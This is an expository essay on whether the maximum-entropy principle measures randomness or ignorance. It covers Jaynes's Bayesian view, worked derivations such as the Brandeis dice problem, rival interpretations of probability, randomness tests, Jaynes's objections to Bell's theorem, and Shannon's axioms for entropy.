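# Does Maximum Entropy Mean Maximum Randomness or Maximum Ignorance? Jaynes's Bayesian Reading and Its Rivals

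## The maximum-entropy rule and the two ways of reading it

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing among the probability distributions that fit the available information. It selects the one with the greatest entropy, a number that is zero when one outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally probable. The physicist Edwin T. Jaynes (1957) introduced the rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* and used it to re-derive the standard results of statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat and pressure by the motion of very many particles. Ecologists now use the rule to model how common different species are, biologists to study proteins, and linguists to study word frequencies.

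Jaynes took the idea from communication engineering. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (Holmes) reports that Jaynes was a graduate student when he came across the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in the Princeton University library. Shannon had derived a formula for the uncertainty about which message a source will send. Physicists already knew the formula. Wolfgang Pauli had applied it to heat in 1933, according to *Some Observations on the Concepts of Information-Theoretic Entropy and Randomness* (Smith, 2001). Jaynes concluded that the engineers and the physicists were relying on the same logic.

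People who apply the rule disagree about what they are maximising. In *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes*, a study of word frequencies, Corral and García del Muro (2020) summarised the rule as making everything as random as possible, but no more. At a colleague's prompting, they added that Jaynes would have preferred "ignorance", which changes the summary to "we should be as ignorant as possible, but no more". Their equations are the same under either wording.

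### Entropy as average surprise

A probability distribution assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome of a trial, and the numbers add up to 1. For one throw of a die, it consists of six numbers. The axioms that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933 let us calculate other probabilities from these six (the probability of an even number, for example, is the sum of three of them). But the axioms don't tell us which numbers to start with, except for outcomes that are certain or impossible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains. The maximum-entropy rule is one proposal for choosing them.

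The definition of entropy starts with the surprise of a single outcome, which is −log p for an outcome of probability p. An outcome that is certain has p = 1 and surprise 0, and surprise grows without limit as p approaches 0. Because the probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, taking the logarithm makes their surprises add. With natural logarithms, the unit of surprise is the nat. Rolling a six on a fair die has a surprise of log 6, or about 1.79 nats, and rolling two sixes in a row has twice that.

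Entropy is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. A fair coin has entropy log 2, about 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, because tails, though surprising, seldom comes up. With n outcomes, the entropy ranges from 0 to log n, and it reaches log n only when every outcome has probability 1/n.

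The word "surprise" suggests that someone is surprised, so it favors Jaynes's side of the dispute. One could equally call −log p the rarity of an outcome, without referring to a person, and the number would be the same.

### Deriving the solution

Suppose that a quantity f takes the value fᵢ when outcome i occurs, and that the only information is that f has the average F. This is a constraint on the distribution. Together with the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, it gives two equations:

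Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢfᵢ = F

With more than two outcomes, two equations usually leave infinitely many distributions standing. To find the one with the greatest entropy, one uses the method of Lagrange multipliers: add each side condition to the quantity to be maximised, multiplied by an unknown constant, and look for the point where all the slopes vanish. Here the combined function is

L = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢfᵢ − F)

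The slope of −p log p is −log p − 1, so setting the slope of L with respect to each pᵢ to zero gives

−log pᵢ − 1 − α + λfᵢ = 0

and therefore

pᵢ = exp(λfᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λfᵢ)

The constant α is now part of Z, the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving F = d log Z/dλ, where F is the average of f, gives the other constant, λ. As λ increases, the average of f increases at a rate equal to the variance of f. That variance is positive unless f is the same for every outcome, so each F strictly between the smallest and largest values of f corresponds to exactly one λ. When λ is zero, the distribution is uniform.

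A vanishing slope does not yet prove a maximum. For the proof, take any rival distribution q with the same average F. Since log pᵢ equals λfᵢ − log Z, the sum −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ depends on q only through its average, and it comes to log Z − λF, which is also H(p). Subtracting H(q) leaves

H(p) − H(q) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The right-hand side is the relative entropy of q with respect to p, a measure of how far q departs from p. It is never negative and is zero only if q and p are the same, so every rival q has lower entropy than p.

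The same method works for several averages, with one multiplier for each. *Maximum information entropy principle and the interpretation of probabilities in statistical mechanics* (Kuić, 2016) works through the general case and then takes f to be the energy of a physical system. The solution becomes exp(−E/kT)/Z, where E is the energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. This is the canonical distribution, which the physicist J. Willard Gibbs had introduced long before for a system in equilibrium with its surroundings.

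Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives an example where f is a less familiar quantity, cos(kx). An impurity atom may sit at any of n sites in a crystal, x is its position, and k is a constant. X-ray experiments have shown that such atoms occupy some sites somewhat more often than others, with cos(kx) averaging 0.3 over many earlier instances. The rule then gives probabilities proportional to exp(λ cos kx), with λ about 0.63, so the most probable sites are about three and a half times as likely as the least probable.

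### Jaynes's die

The standard illustration comes from lectures that Jaynes gave at the Brandeis summer school in 1962. *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) reproduces his wording. Someone tossed a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. The problem is what probability to assign to each face on the next toss.

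Here f is the number of spots. Write x for exp(λ), so that the six probabilities are proportional to x, x², x³ and so on up to x⁶. An average of 4.5 means that the sum of (n − 4.5)xⁿ over the six faces is zero, and after clearing common factors this becomes

3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0

The equation has one positive solution, x ≈ 1.449, so λ is about 0.371. Each face is therefore about 1.449 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot. The last row below gives the resulting probabilities, and the three rows above it give other distributions that also average 4.5.

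| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4 and 5, equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 to 6, equally | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Six half the time, the rest equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.498 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |

A uniform die has entropy 1.792 nats, so learning the average lowers the entropy by about 0.18 nats, roughly the difference between six equally probable faces and five. The entropy falls further in the other rows. The second row, for example, gives zero probability to ones and twos, although both are compatible with an average of 4.5.

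### Two readings of six numbers

On the randomness reading, the numbers in the last row describe a die, or a die together with the way people throw it. The die favours the high faces just enough to average 4.5 and is otherwise as random as possible. This way of speaking is common in the sciences that borrow the rule. *Invariance in ecological pattern* presents the ecologist John Harte's model of species abundances as an analysis of "maximum randomness". *An introduction to the maximum entropy approach and its application to inference*, written for biologists, starts from the old association of entropy with disorder, explains disorder as randomness or the absence of patterns, and makes the idea exact by counting the arrangements consistent with what one observes.

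On the ignorance reading, the same numbers describe someone who knows the average and nothing else about the die. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) says to select, from the distributions that agree with what we know, the one that reflects "maximum ignorance about everything else". In 1968 Jaynes wrote of the distribution that "assumes the least". Quantum mechanics aside, Kuić, who follows Jaynes, sees no reason to regard any particular distribution as the true one for a system.

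The two readings differ over what would show the probabilities to be wrong. Suppose the next ten thousand throws bring sixes half the time. The probabilities were wrong if they described the die, but they may have been exactly right if they described what somebody knew, and that person has now learned something. Jaynes drew this conclusion for physics in 1957, arguing that the results are still the best estimates the information allowed, whether or not they agree with experiment. *Inferring Contacting Residues within and between Proteins* makes the same point about the uniform distribution, that giving equal probabilities to n possibilities that nothing distinguishes is not a claim that they "are going to occur equally frequently".

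Defenders of the randomness reading have to show that actual dice tend to be as random as their averages allow, while defenders of the ignorance reading have to show that entropy is the right measure of ignorance. The 2008 *Lectures* concede that the second claim is the weakest part of their own justification.

### What "random" can mean

The randomness reading also depends on what "random" means, and the word has several ordinary meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* begins by distinguishing haphazard outcomes, unpredictable outcomes and outcomes that occur by chance.

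Whether an outcome is unpredictable depends on who is predicting it. The top card of a shuffled pack is unpredictable to the player but predictable to the cheat who marked it. Chance belongs to the process that produces an outcome. A tossed coin may land heads by chance, but chance plays no part when somebody sets the coin down heads up. Patternlessness is a property of a sequence of results in which no regularity can be found. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined this idea precisely in 1966 using statistical tests. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness*, each test corresponds to a set of sequences that has probability zero and that a computation can specify, and a sequence is random if it belongs to no such set.

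These properties don't always occur together. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, so a chance process can produce a very simple pattern. The philosopher Thomas Icard notes that there may also be ways to get a patternless object other than by chance. And if somebody copies a patternless sequence, anyone who has the original can predict every entry of the copy.

Smith bases entropy on the absence of pattern. He calls a repeatable experiment random if no statistical test available to the experimenter can detect any pattern in its outcomes. If such an experiment has N outcomes, each has probability 1/N, and the entropy is log N. Most experiments have outcomes with unequal probabilities, and Smith models these by grouping the equally likely outcomes of a random experiment. Suppose a box holds ten tickets, five marked 6 and one each marked 1 to 5. Drawing a ticket is a random experiment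 with N = 10, and reading the mark gives the probabilities in the third row of the table. Before the draw, one's ignorance about which ticket will come out is log 10. If the mark is 6, five tickets remain possible, so ignorance falls by log 2 to log 5. If the mark is 1, only one ticket is possible, so ignorance falls by log 10 to zero. In general, reading a mark of probability p removes −log p of ignorance. The average removed is −Σ p log p, which for this box is 1.498 nats.

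The argument needs no approximation and works for small numbers of outcomes, whereas many textbook derivations assume very large numbers. (No finite box matches the maximum-entropy die exactly, since x is irrational. For such cases Smith uses measure theory, measuring volumes instead of counting tickets.) To reach the maximum-entropy rule, Smith then supposes that repeated outcomes show no pattern except a fixed average. He states that this is equivalent to maximising entropy under that constraint, and derives the exponential solution. The argument depends mostly on this equivalence, which he asserts without proof.

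Smith's definition of randomness as patternlessness also depends on what an experimenter can find out. A casino die is random by his definition, but if a high-speed camera made it possible to predict each roll from the die's first movements, the same rolls would no longer be random. A very slightly loaded die also counts as random if its spots would wear off before there were enough rolls to reveal the bias. Smith himself treats "absolute randomness" and complete ignorance of the outcome as the same thing.

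### Four views of probability

Behind the two readings of entropy lie older disagreements about probability itself.

On the frequency view, which Hans Reichenbach and Richard von Mises developed, the probability of a six is the share of sixes in a long series of throws, or the limit that this share approaches. Von Mises restricted the concept to events that occur repeatedly and to large collections of similar things. He also required the series to have no pattern, which rules out a device that shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in endless rotation. For a frequentist, 0.347 is a prediction of about 347 sixes in every thousand throws, and Jaynes's question about the next toss makes sense only as a question about the series that toss belongs to.

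Others hold that a single toss has its own probability, called its chance, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes or on whether the die is ever tossed again. Frequencies are then evidence about chances but not identical to them, since a fair coin can produce any sequence of heads and tails. The philosopher David Lewis tied chance to belief with his Principal Principle. It says, roughly, that someone who knows the chance of an outcome is one third, and has no more informative evidence, should believe in that outcome to degree one third. The best candidates for chances come from quantum mechanics. On the conventional view, classical physics has no fundamental chances because its laws are deterministic, so the chances of a tumbling die are disputed.

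A credence is a person's degree of belief, as shown by the bets they would accept. On the personal view, which the statistician L. J. Savage championed, credences must obey the axioms of probability, but two people with the same information can reasonably differ. After learning that the average is 4.5, one person may settle on the last row of the table and another on the third. Someone who holds this view can accept that entropy measures a person's uncertainty and still see no duty to maximise it.

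Objective Bayesians also take probabilities to be degrees of belief, but they deny this freedom. Jaynes, an objective Bayesian, held in 1968 that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. These probabilities are subjective in that they describe a state of knowledge, and objective in that they don't depend on the user's personality. On this view, anyone who knows only the average should answer 0.347. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, similarly writes that Jaynes's reason for the rule was that the distribution with the greatest entropy is "maximally non-committal" about whatever the evidence leaves open.

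### Why the formula does not settle the matter

Whether H measures randomness, ignorance or something else depends on what the numbers in it represent, and the mathematics doesn't specify that. H is defined for any list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For example, if a kilogram of sand is divided among six buckets in the proportions of the last row, the shares have an entropy of 1.614 nats, which measures only how evenly the sand is divided.

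The constraint is just as open. "The average is 4.5" may refer to the tosses already made, to the chances of the die, or to what a person expects of the next toss. In Jaynes's problem the report is about past tosses and the question about a future one, and he presents his solution as what follows "if we interpret the data as imposing the mean value constraint". The derivation starts after that step. (Some critics would use Bayes' theorem here instead, which is a separate dispute.)

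A calculation by van Enk shows how much depends on the choice. He supposes that the die has chances and that a person has credences about them. He then applies the maximum-entropy rule to those credences, with the same average of 4.5 that Jaynes used and a uniform starting measure over the possible sets of chances. The resulting probabilities for the next toss are 0.068, 0.083, 0.106, 0.145, 0.218 and 0.380, which differ from Jaynes's.

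The two readings differ most clearly in an example with both a die and a person, though both sides can agree on every figure in it. A workshop has weighted a die so that six has a chance of one half and every other face a chance of one tenth. The die's average is 4.5, and the entropy of its chances is 1.498. A visitor who knows only the average applies the maximum-entropy rule and gets a distribution with entropy 1.614. That figure is too high if entropy measures the randomness of the die, but correct if it measures what the visitor does not know. When the workshop explains the weighting, the visitor adopts the chances as credences, and the entropy of those credences drops to 1.498 even though the die has not changed.

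## Jaynes: probability describes a state of knowledge

Jaynes's reading of entropy follows from his view that probabilities describe what somebody knows, because what entropy measures depends on what its probabilities represent. He developed this view over some forty years, and it grew stricter as he did.

### 1957: physics as inference

Jaynes began the 1957 paper in 1951 as a private communication to the physicist George Uhlenbeck, hoping to win his support for using information theory in statistical mechanics. Physicists already had formulas that worked for a gas in equilibrium, but the usual justification relied on assumptions that don't follow from the laws of mechanics. One was ergodicity, which says roughly that a system left to itself eventually passes close to every state its energy allows, so that its average over a long time equals an average over all those states.

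Jaynes proposed to do without such assumptions by separating the physics from the statistics. The physics consists of a correct list of the states a system can be in. The rest is inference from that list and a few known averages to what one should expect to observe. Shannon had proved that H is the only measure of uncertainty that meets a few simple conditions, which gave Jaynes a reason to maximise H rather than some other quantity. The familiar formulas followed, and he called the result "subjective statistical mechanics".

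### 1968: one state of knowledge, one set of probabilities

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes rejected Savage's personal view of probability, which comes close to what the word "subjective" suggests, that people may pick whatever probabilities they like. He argued that personal probability "belongs to the field of psychology" and has no place in applied statistics. He still valued expert judgement, and wrote that a competent engineer's opinion of a machine's reliability can be worth as much as a random experiment. But he said the opinion gets its worth from the calculations of stress and wear behind it, and that the statistician should use those calculations.

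Jaynes was just as dissatisfied with the orthodox statisticians. They refused to use a prior, the distribution a person starts from before new data arrive, unless it came from observed frequencies. If we know that a quantity θ is at most 6, an analysis that leaves this out can still return 8 as the best estimate of θ, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 9.

Jaynes required that the same information always lead to the same prior. He admitted that this requirement may look too trivial to have any content, and on its own it has very little. For example, a rule that always gave rolling a six a probability of 0.9, regardless of the information, would satisfy it. The requirement has consequences only when combined with a method for turning information into numbers, and Jaynes's methods work with only one kind of information.

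He called this kind of information testable, meaning that for any proposed distribution of θ, there is a procedure that settles whether the distribution agrees with the information. "θ is less than 6" is testable because we can check whether the distribution puts any probability at 6 or above. Laplace bet, at odds of 11,000 to 1, that his estimate of Saturn's mass was off by less than one part in a hundred. His statement becomes testable once we know exactly what he meant, and it helps to know which distribution he used in his calculation. But if we know only that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that θ might exceed 100, no known method can use that information, even if we respect Jones's judgment.

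Jaynes also counted as testable the statement that θ has at least a 90% probability of exceeding 10, though he was less sure that it would lead to a unique prior. A similar statement about a die does lead to one. If the next throw has at least a 90% probability of showing more than three, the maximum-entropy rule assigns a probability of 0.3 to each of four, five and six, and 1/30 to each of one, two and three.

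He also treated the average of some quantity in previous measurements as testable. But like the reported average of the die, this average restricts the prior only if we decide that the distribution must have the same average, and his definition doesn't require that.

### Dependent on information, independent of the person

Jaynes continued to call probabilities both subjective and objective. *Honesty in Inference*, a 2004 American Scientist review of his posthumous book, quotes his 1990 explanation that probabilities represent human information but don't depend on anyone's "personality, opinions, or hopes".

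In 1985 Jaynes compared probability with simultaneity in Einstein's theory of relativity. Two flashes of lightning may be simultaneous for someone standing beside a railway but not for a passenger on a moving train. This depends on how the observer is moving, not on the observer's opinion, and two passengers in the same carriage will agree. Jaynes thought that probability depends on a person's information in the same way. The comparison somewhat overstates what his theory could do, since relativity has a formula for every state of uniform motion, while Jaynes had rules only for some testable information.

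Jaynes also said in 1985 that he had changed his mind since 1957 and no longer thought any application of probability needed a frequency interpretation. He had already moved far in that direction by 1968. Statisticians commonly held that the probability of data given a hypothesis has a clear meaning as a frequency, but that a prior does not. Jaynes answered that hardly anyone ever checks those frequencies, and that merely being able to imagine an experiment can't be essential to the meaning of a number. In *Some random observations*, Jaynes (1985) predicted that future generations would find it strange that people had ever tied inference to frequencies.

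Jaynes kept frequencies in his system as things to predict. In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes (1989) described a frequency as a property of the real world that we measure or estimate, and a probability as something we assign to represent what we know. When the two disagree, we learn that an unknown factor is at work. He compared rejecting a calculation for that reason to disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell keeps ringing.

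### The mind projection fallacy

Late in 1987 Jaynes found a name for a mistake that had bothered him, he said, for forty years. He called it the mind projection fallacy, after the way a film projector makes marks on a small strip of film look like objects moving across a screen. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, a lecture from 1989 that he revised in 1994, distinguished two forms:

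- (A) People take something they have imagined for a real property of nature.
- (B) People take their own ignorance for indecision on nature's part.

Jaynes found form A in everyday talk of "random variables" and "disorder", which makes randomness and disorder sound like physical properties such as mass or length. He also found it in the reasoning of the mathematician Mark Kac. Ludwig Boltzmann's standard equation for gases seemed to Kac to require that the particles' joint distribution split into a separate factor for each particle, and he wondered why nature should prepare such a strange distribution at the start. Jaynes told him that nature prepares only states, not distributions, but Kac thought he was joking.

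If Jaynes is right, the randomness reading of entropy is an instance of form A. Someone who says a die is as random as its average allows is treating a distribution that represents incomplete information as a property of the die.

But naming a fallacy does not show that anyone has committed it. In the same lecture, Jaynes praised scientists who imagine hypotheses and then test them against observation. A person who proposes that a die has a chance of one half of landing six, and throws it many times to find out, seems to be doing that. To show that this person commits the mind projection fallacy, Jaynes needed a separate argument that dice and coins have no such chances.

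### A jar lid in the kitchen

He attempted this in *Physics of "Random Experiments"* (Jaynes, 1994), a draft chapter of his book. The statistician Harald Cramér had written that the probabilities of a die's faces are physical constants of the die. Jaynes objected that the laws of mechanics leave no doubt that the frequencies also depend on how people throw it. While a coin is in the air, its angular momentum keeps a fixed direction, so a practised tosser who gives it the right twist at launch can keep heads on top for the whole flight while the coin appears to tumble. If the tosser then catches the coin flat in the hand, any bias in the coin doesn't affect the result.

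Jaynes tried a harder case in which the coin lands on the floor and bounces. His biased coin was a pickle jar lid, 2⅝ inches across, with its centre of gravity about 0.12 inches from its geometrical centre. He called it "heads" when the lid landed inside up. After ten practice tosses with each method, he threw it about six feet up and let it fall on linoleum.

| Way of tossing | Tosses | Heads |
|---|---|---|
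| Wobbling flight with heads on top | 100 | 99 |
| Wobbling flight with tails on top | 50 | 0 |
| Spinning on edge about a vertical axis | 100 | 0 |
| Turning over and over about a horizontal axis | 100 | 54 |

The same lid came up heads anywhere from never to almost always. Jaynes concluded that a coin has no physical probability of heads. A long run of heads therefore doesn't show that the coin is biased, since the tosser may be responsible.

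His results count heavily against Cramér, but less against someone who says that the chance belongs to the coin together with a way of tossing it. Jaynes anticipated this answer and asked what exactly the fair way of tossing is, and how high, for example, the coin must go. The mathematical statistician Richard Gill supplies part of a reply in *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position*. He points out that in coin tossing and card shuffling small differences at the start grow exponentially, so very different assumptions about the starting conditions lead to nearly the same probabilities for the result. That would explain why people who toss vigorously and without Jaynes's skill all get about half heads, with no need to fix an exact height. But deriving a probability still requires some distribution over the starting conditions, and Jaynes could ask whether this distribution describes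 the tosser's hand or our ignorance of it.

### Can anyone test for randomness?

Jaynes went further and denied that there could be any statistical test for randomness, just as there is none for ugliness or foolishness, because he thought such qualities exist only in the observer's mind.

His example is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for events such as clicks of a Geiger counter. Suppose that the probability of an event in any very short time dt is r dt, whatever happens at other times. Let h(t) be the probability of no event up to time t. For there to be none up to t + dt, there must be none up to t and then none in the next instant, so

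h(t + dt) = h(t)(1 − r dt)

and therefore h(t) = exp(−rt). Adding up the probabilities of all the possible times for exactly n events gives

P(n) = exp(−rt)(rt)ⁿ/n!

If events average three an hour, the probability of no events in a given hour is about 0.05, and the probability of exactly three is about 0.22.

According to Jaynes, some writers argued that if the observed frequencies match this formula, the events must be causally independent of each other. He answered that one could write a hundred different computer programs whose output matches the formula even though each event completely determines the time of the next. One simple program starts with a suitable fraction u between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 16,807 and keeps only the part after the decimal point as the new u. It repeats this step to produce a list of fractions, and for each one it waits −(log u)/3 hours before the next event.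 The hourly counts will look like those of a Poisson process with an average of three events an hour. Someone who didn't know the rule would have almost no chance of finding it by collecting more counts, and might claim that no rule exists.

Statisticians can answer part of this by pointing out that their tests have a more modest purpose. A fair coin gives every sequence of twenty tosses the same probability, about one in a million, so no sequence is more random than another in that respect. As *Randomness Tests* explains, a test addresses a stated model, such as the fair coin, and separates the outcomes that would lead us to reject that model from the rest. Which outcomes would lead us to reject it depends on the alternatives we have in mind. Twenty heads in a row count against the fair coin because a two-headed coin would make them certain. The program above passes a test that only compares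 hourly counts with the formula. But a test designed for the program's rule would recover u from the length of one gap, predict the next gap, and detect the program almost at once.

Randomness can be defined as passing every test only if the class of tests is limited. Von Mises came close to defining it without such a limit. Downey and Hirschfeldt (2024) describe his approach, which is to choose some places in the sequence by a rule, look only at those places, and check that the share of heads there still approaches one half. Each rule gives its own test, but no sequence can pass for all rules, because one of them picks out exactly the places where heads occurred. Martin-Löf limited the class to tests that a computation can specify. Under his definition, no infinite sequence produced by a program, including any of Jaynes's, is random, because the set containing only that sequence has probability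 zero and a computation can specify it.

This makes randomness much less like ugliness than Jaynes claimed, because everyone who applies the same test to the same data gets the same answer. But Martin-Löf's definition applies to infinite sequences, and experimenters have only finite ones, so Jaynes was right that no amount of data can show the absence of every rule.

He drew a practical moral as well. When it comes to an actual calculation, he wrote, everyone uses "random" as a synonym for "unknown", so we should ask which quantities are known. Suppose that two doctors each treat 100 patients and see 70 cures. One had planned to stop after 100 patients, and the other had planned to go on until the cure rate was clearly above 60%. Orthodox methods treat the number of cures as the random quantity in the first case and the number of patients in the second, and can draw different conclusions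 from identical data. Jaynes found this absurd, because both doctors know the same thing about the treatment. (An orthodox statistician would answer that the plan affects how often the method misleads people in the long run, which is what orthodox methods try to control.)

"Unknown" also doesn't capture everything "random" means, since a patternless sequence is known to anyone who has a copy of it. Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, sees little systematic connection between randomness and credence.

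### Quantum chances

Radioactive atoms are a harder case than coins and programs, whose underlying laws are deterministic. On the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum theory, which Jaynes associated with the physicist Niels Bohr, the theory gives only probabilities for what an individual atom will do, and there is nothing further to know. Jaynes considered this a pure case of form B. He argued that no experiment could demonstrate that an event has no cause; experimenters could at most report that they had found none, and in this case they weren't looking for one because the theory implied that none existed.

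The physicist John Bell had in fact shown, in 1964, how to test a large class of hidden causes without having to find them. A source sends two particles to distant stations. At each station an experimenter measures one particle along one of two directions and gets +1 or −1. Suppose that the particles carry a hidden state that settles all the possible results in advance: x₁ or x₂ at the first station, depending on the direction, and y₁ or y₂ at the second. Suppose also that the result at one station doesn't depend on the direction that the other experimenter chooses. Now consider

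x₁y₂ − x₁y₁ − x₂y₁ − x₂y₂ = x₁(y₂ − y₁) − x₂(y₁ + y₂)

Since y₁ and y₂ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore 2 or −2 for every pair of particles, and its average cannot exceed 2. Experimenters can measure only one of the four products on each pair, but if they choose the directions independently of the hidden state, they can estimate each product's average from the pairs on which they measured it.

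For suitable particles, quantum theory predicts an average product of −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. With directions of 0° and 90° at one station and 45° and 135° at the other, the average product is 0.707 for one pair of directions and −0.707 for the other three. The expression then equals 2√2, or about 2.83. Gill reports that a 1998 experiment with about 15,000 photon pairs gave 2.73.

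Jaynes knew of earlier experiments with the same verdict, and he accepted their data. In 1989 he blamed two hidden assumptions in Bell's argument. The first concerns this equation, in which A and B are the results, a and b the directions, and s the hidden state:

P(A, B | a, b, s) = P(A | a, s) × P(B | b, s)

The rules of probability alone, Jaynes pointed out, give only

P(A, B | a, b, s) = P(A | B, a, b, s) × P(B | a, b, s)

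Bell had removed B and b from the first factor because the distant measurement can't influence A. But one event can be evidence about another without influencing it. Suppose an urn holds a single red ball, and we draw balls without putting them back. If we learn that the second draw was red, we know that the first was not, although the second draw had no effect on the first. Jaynes concluded that nothing travels faster than light in these experiments except "a logical inference".

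The urn example is correct, but it doesn't affect Bell's argument. Potvin explains in *Influence and Inference in Bell's Theorem* that Bell's equation is a physical hypothesis, not a mistake in probability theory. The general product rule holds for any three dice, and if someone shakes them thoroughly, it reduces to multiplying three separate probabilities. The shorter formula is a special case that contains physical information about the shaking. Gill has an example that works even if all the probabilities are credences. It uses pairs of identical dice, half with only the numbers 1 to 3 and half with only 4 to 6. We send one die of a pair to Amsterdam and the other to Baghdad. If the Amsterdam die shows a 2, we know that the Baghdad die will show a low number too. But somebody who already knew which kind of pair it was would learn nothing about Baghdad from the Amsterdam result. The hidden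 state in Bell's equation includes everything about the pair that matters, so given that state, we should learn nothing more from the distant result.

*On Bell-Like Inequalities for Testing Local Realism* (2014) suggests, more charitably, that Jaynes may have seen that Bell was adding a hypothesis and doubted only that it correctly expressed the absence of distant influences. In that case he should have given his readers a better definition, and Gill complains that he never did.

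Jaynes's second objection was that Bell had ignored time. If the hidden states of the two particles oscillate in step, the exact moment of each measurement could determine its result. Gill ruled out this explanation by modelling the experiment with three computers, two for the measuring stations and one for the source. The computers may run any program, keep any records, and exchange any messages between rounds, so their states can vary with time in any way. In each round, a coin toss sets the measurement direction at each station, and neither station receives the other's direction before it produces its result. Gill proved that over 15,000 rounds the probability that the computers match the quantum prediction is less than 1 in 10³².

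At the 1988 meeting where Jaynes presented these objections, he heard of the physicist Steve Gull's similar theorem that nobody can program two separate computers to imitate the quantum results. He asked for a year to look for its hidden assumptions. *Gull's theorem revisited* (Gill, 2020) filled a gap in Gull's outline and confirmed the theorem. The theorem implies that quantum theory is incompatible with three assumptions taken together: that influences travel no faster than light, that measurements we didn't make would have had definite results, and that no conspiracy links the hidden states to the choice of directions.

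For years, experiments also left loopholes because they lost many particles or placed the measurement stations too close together. Gill once suggested that quantum theory might make a perfect test impossible, and he urged experimenters to prove him wrong. In 2015 a team in Delft did so, violating the Bell inequality with both loopholes closed in a single experiment.

So the local hidden causes that Jaynes hoped for are ruled out, unless one accepts the conspiracy. But his claim that no experiment can show an event to be uncaused still stands. Bohmian mechanics, which Potvin describes, is a deterministic theory in which particles follow definite paths, yet it makes all the predictions of standard quantum theory. Its probabilities come from a spread of starting positions, much as Jaynes would have wished, but it allows influences between distant particles. Gill adds that any proof that quantum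 results are irreducibly random, rather than determined by hidden starting conditions, must first assume that we can produce randomness ourselves when we choose the directions.

The ignorance reading of entropy does not require Jaynes to be right that probability can describe only a state of knowledge. Someone who believes that atoms have irreducible chances may still not know what those chances are, and will have credences about what the atoms will do. The entropy of those credences measures that person's uncertainty.

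## The case that entropy measures ignorance

Jaynes's reading needs an argument that the distribution with the greatest entropy assumes the least. Shannon supplied the first part in 1948. He considered someone who knows the probabilities of several outcomes but nothing else about which will occur, and looked for a number H that measures this person's uncertainty.

### Shannon's three conditions

Shannon required the following of H:

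- A small change in the probabilities changes H only slightly.
- When all outcomes are equally probable, H increases with their number.
- If we split a choice into two successive choices, the H of the whole equals the H of the first choice plus the average H of the second.

Shannon illustrated the third condition, grouping, with the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose that these are the probabilities that a friend will arrive by train, bus or taxi. We could ask at once which of the three it will be. Or we could first ask whether the friend is coming by rail or by road, which is an even choice, and ask about the bus and the taxi only if the answer is "by road". The bus then has probability 2/3 and the taxi 1/3. Grouping requires that

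H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

The factor ½ is there because the second question comes up only half the time. The formula −Σ p log p meets the requirement, since 1.011 = 0.693 + ½ × 0.637.

The proof that no other formula meets all three conditions starts with n equally probable outcomes, whose uncertainty we call A(n). We can pick one outcome out of eight by choosing between two halves three times, so grouping gives A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s). Since 3¹² lies between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, the second condition puts 12A(3) between 19A(2) and 20A(2). The ratio A(3)/A(2) is therefore between 1.58 and 1.67, and so is log 3/log 2. Higher powers narrow this interval as much as we like, so the two ratios are equal. The same holds for any other pair of numbers, so A(n) is a constant times log n.

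For unequal probabilities, Smith's method of marking equally probable tickets works here too. If we mark three of six tickets "train", two "bus" and one "taxi", H is the uncertainty about the mark, and grouping gives

log 6 = H + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1

and solving for H gives −Σ p log p. This works for all probabilities that are fractions, and the first condition extends it to the rest. Only the unit remains free.

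Entropy behaves as a measure of ignorance should. For example, on average, learning one fact never raises our uncertainty about another. It can in a particular case, as when someone who is 90% sure that a train will run hears rumours of a strike and becomes less sure.

The argument depends mostly on the word "average" in the third condition. The quantity 1 − Σ p² is also zero when one outcome is certain, and it meets the first two conditions. For the friend's journey it comes to 0.611, but the two-stage calculation gives 0.5 + ½ × 0.444, or 0.722, so it fails grouping. It would pass if we multiplied the second term by ¼, the square of the probability of reaching the second question. Korbel (2026), in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, shows how similar changes to the averaging produce whole families of other entropies. Anyone who relies on Shannon's theorem has to accept that uncertainty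 about a later question counts in exact proportion to the probability that the question arises. That is natural if each question takes the same effort to answer, but it hardly follows from the ordinary idea of ignorance. Shannon said that his theory did not need the theorem, and that the real justification of H lay in its consequences for communication.

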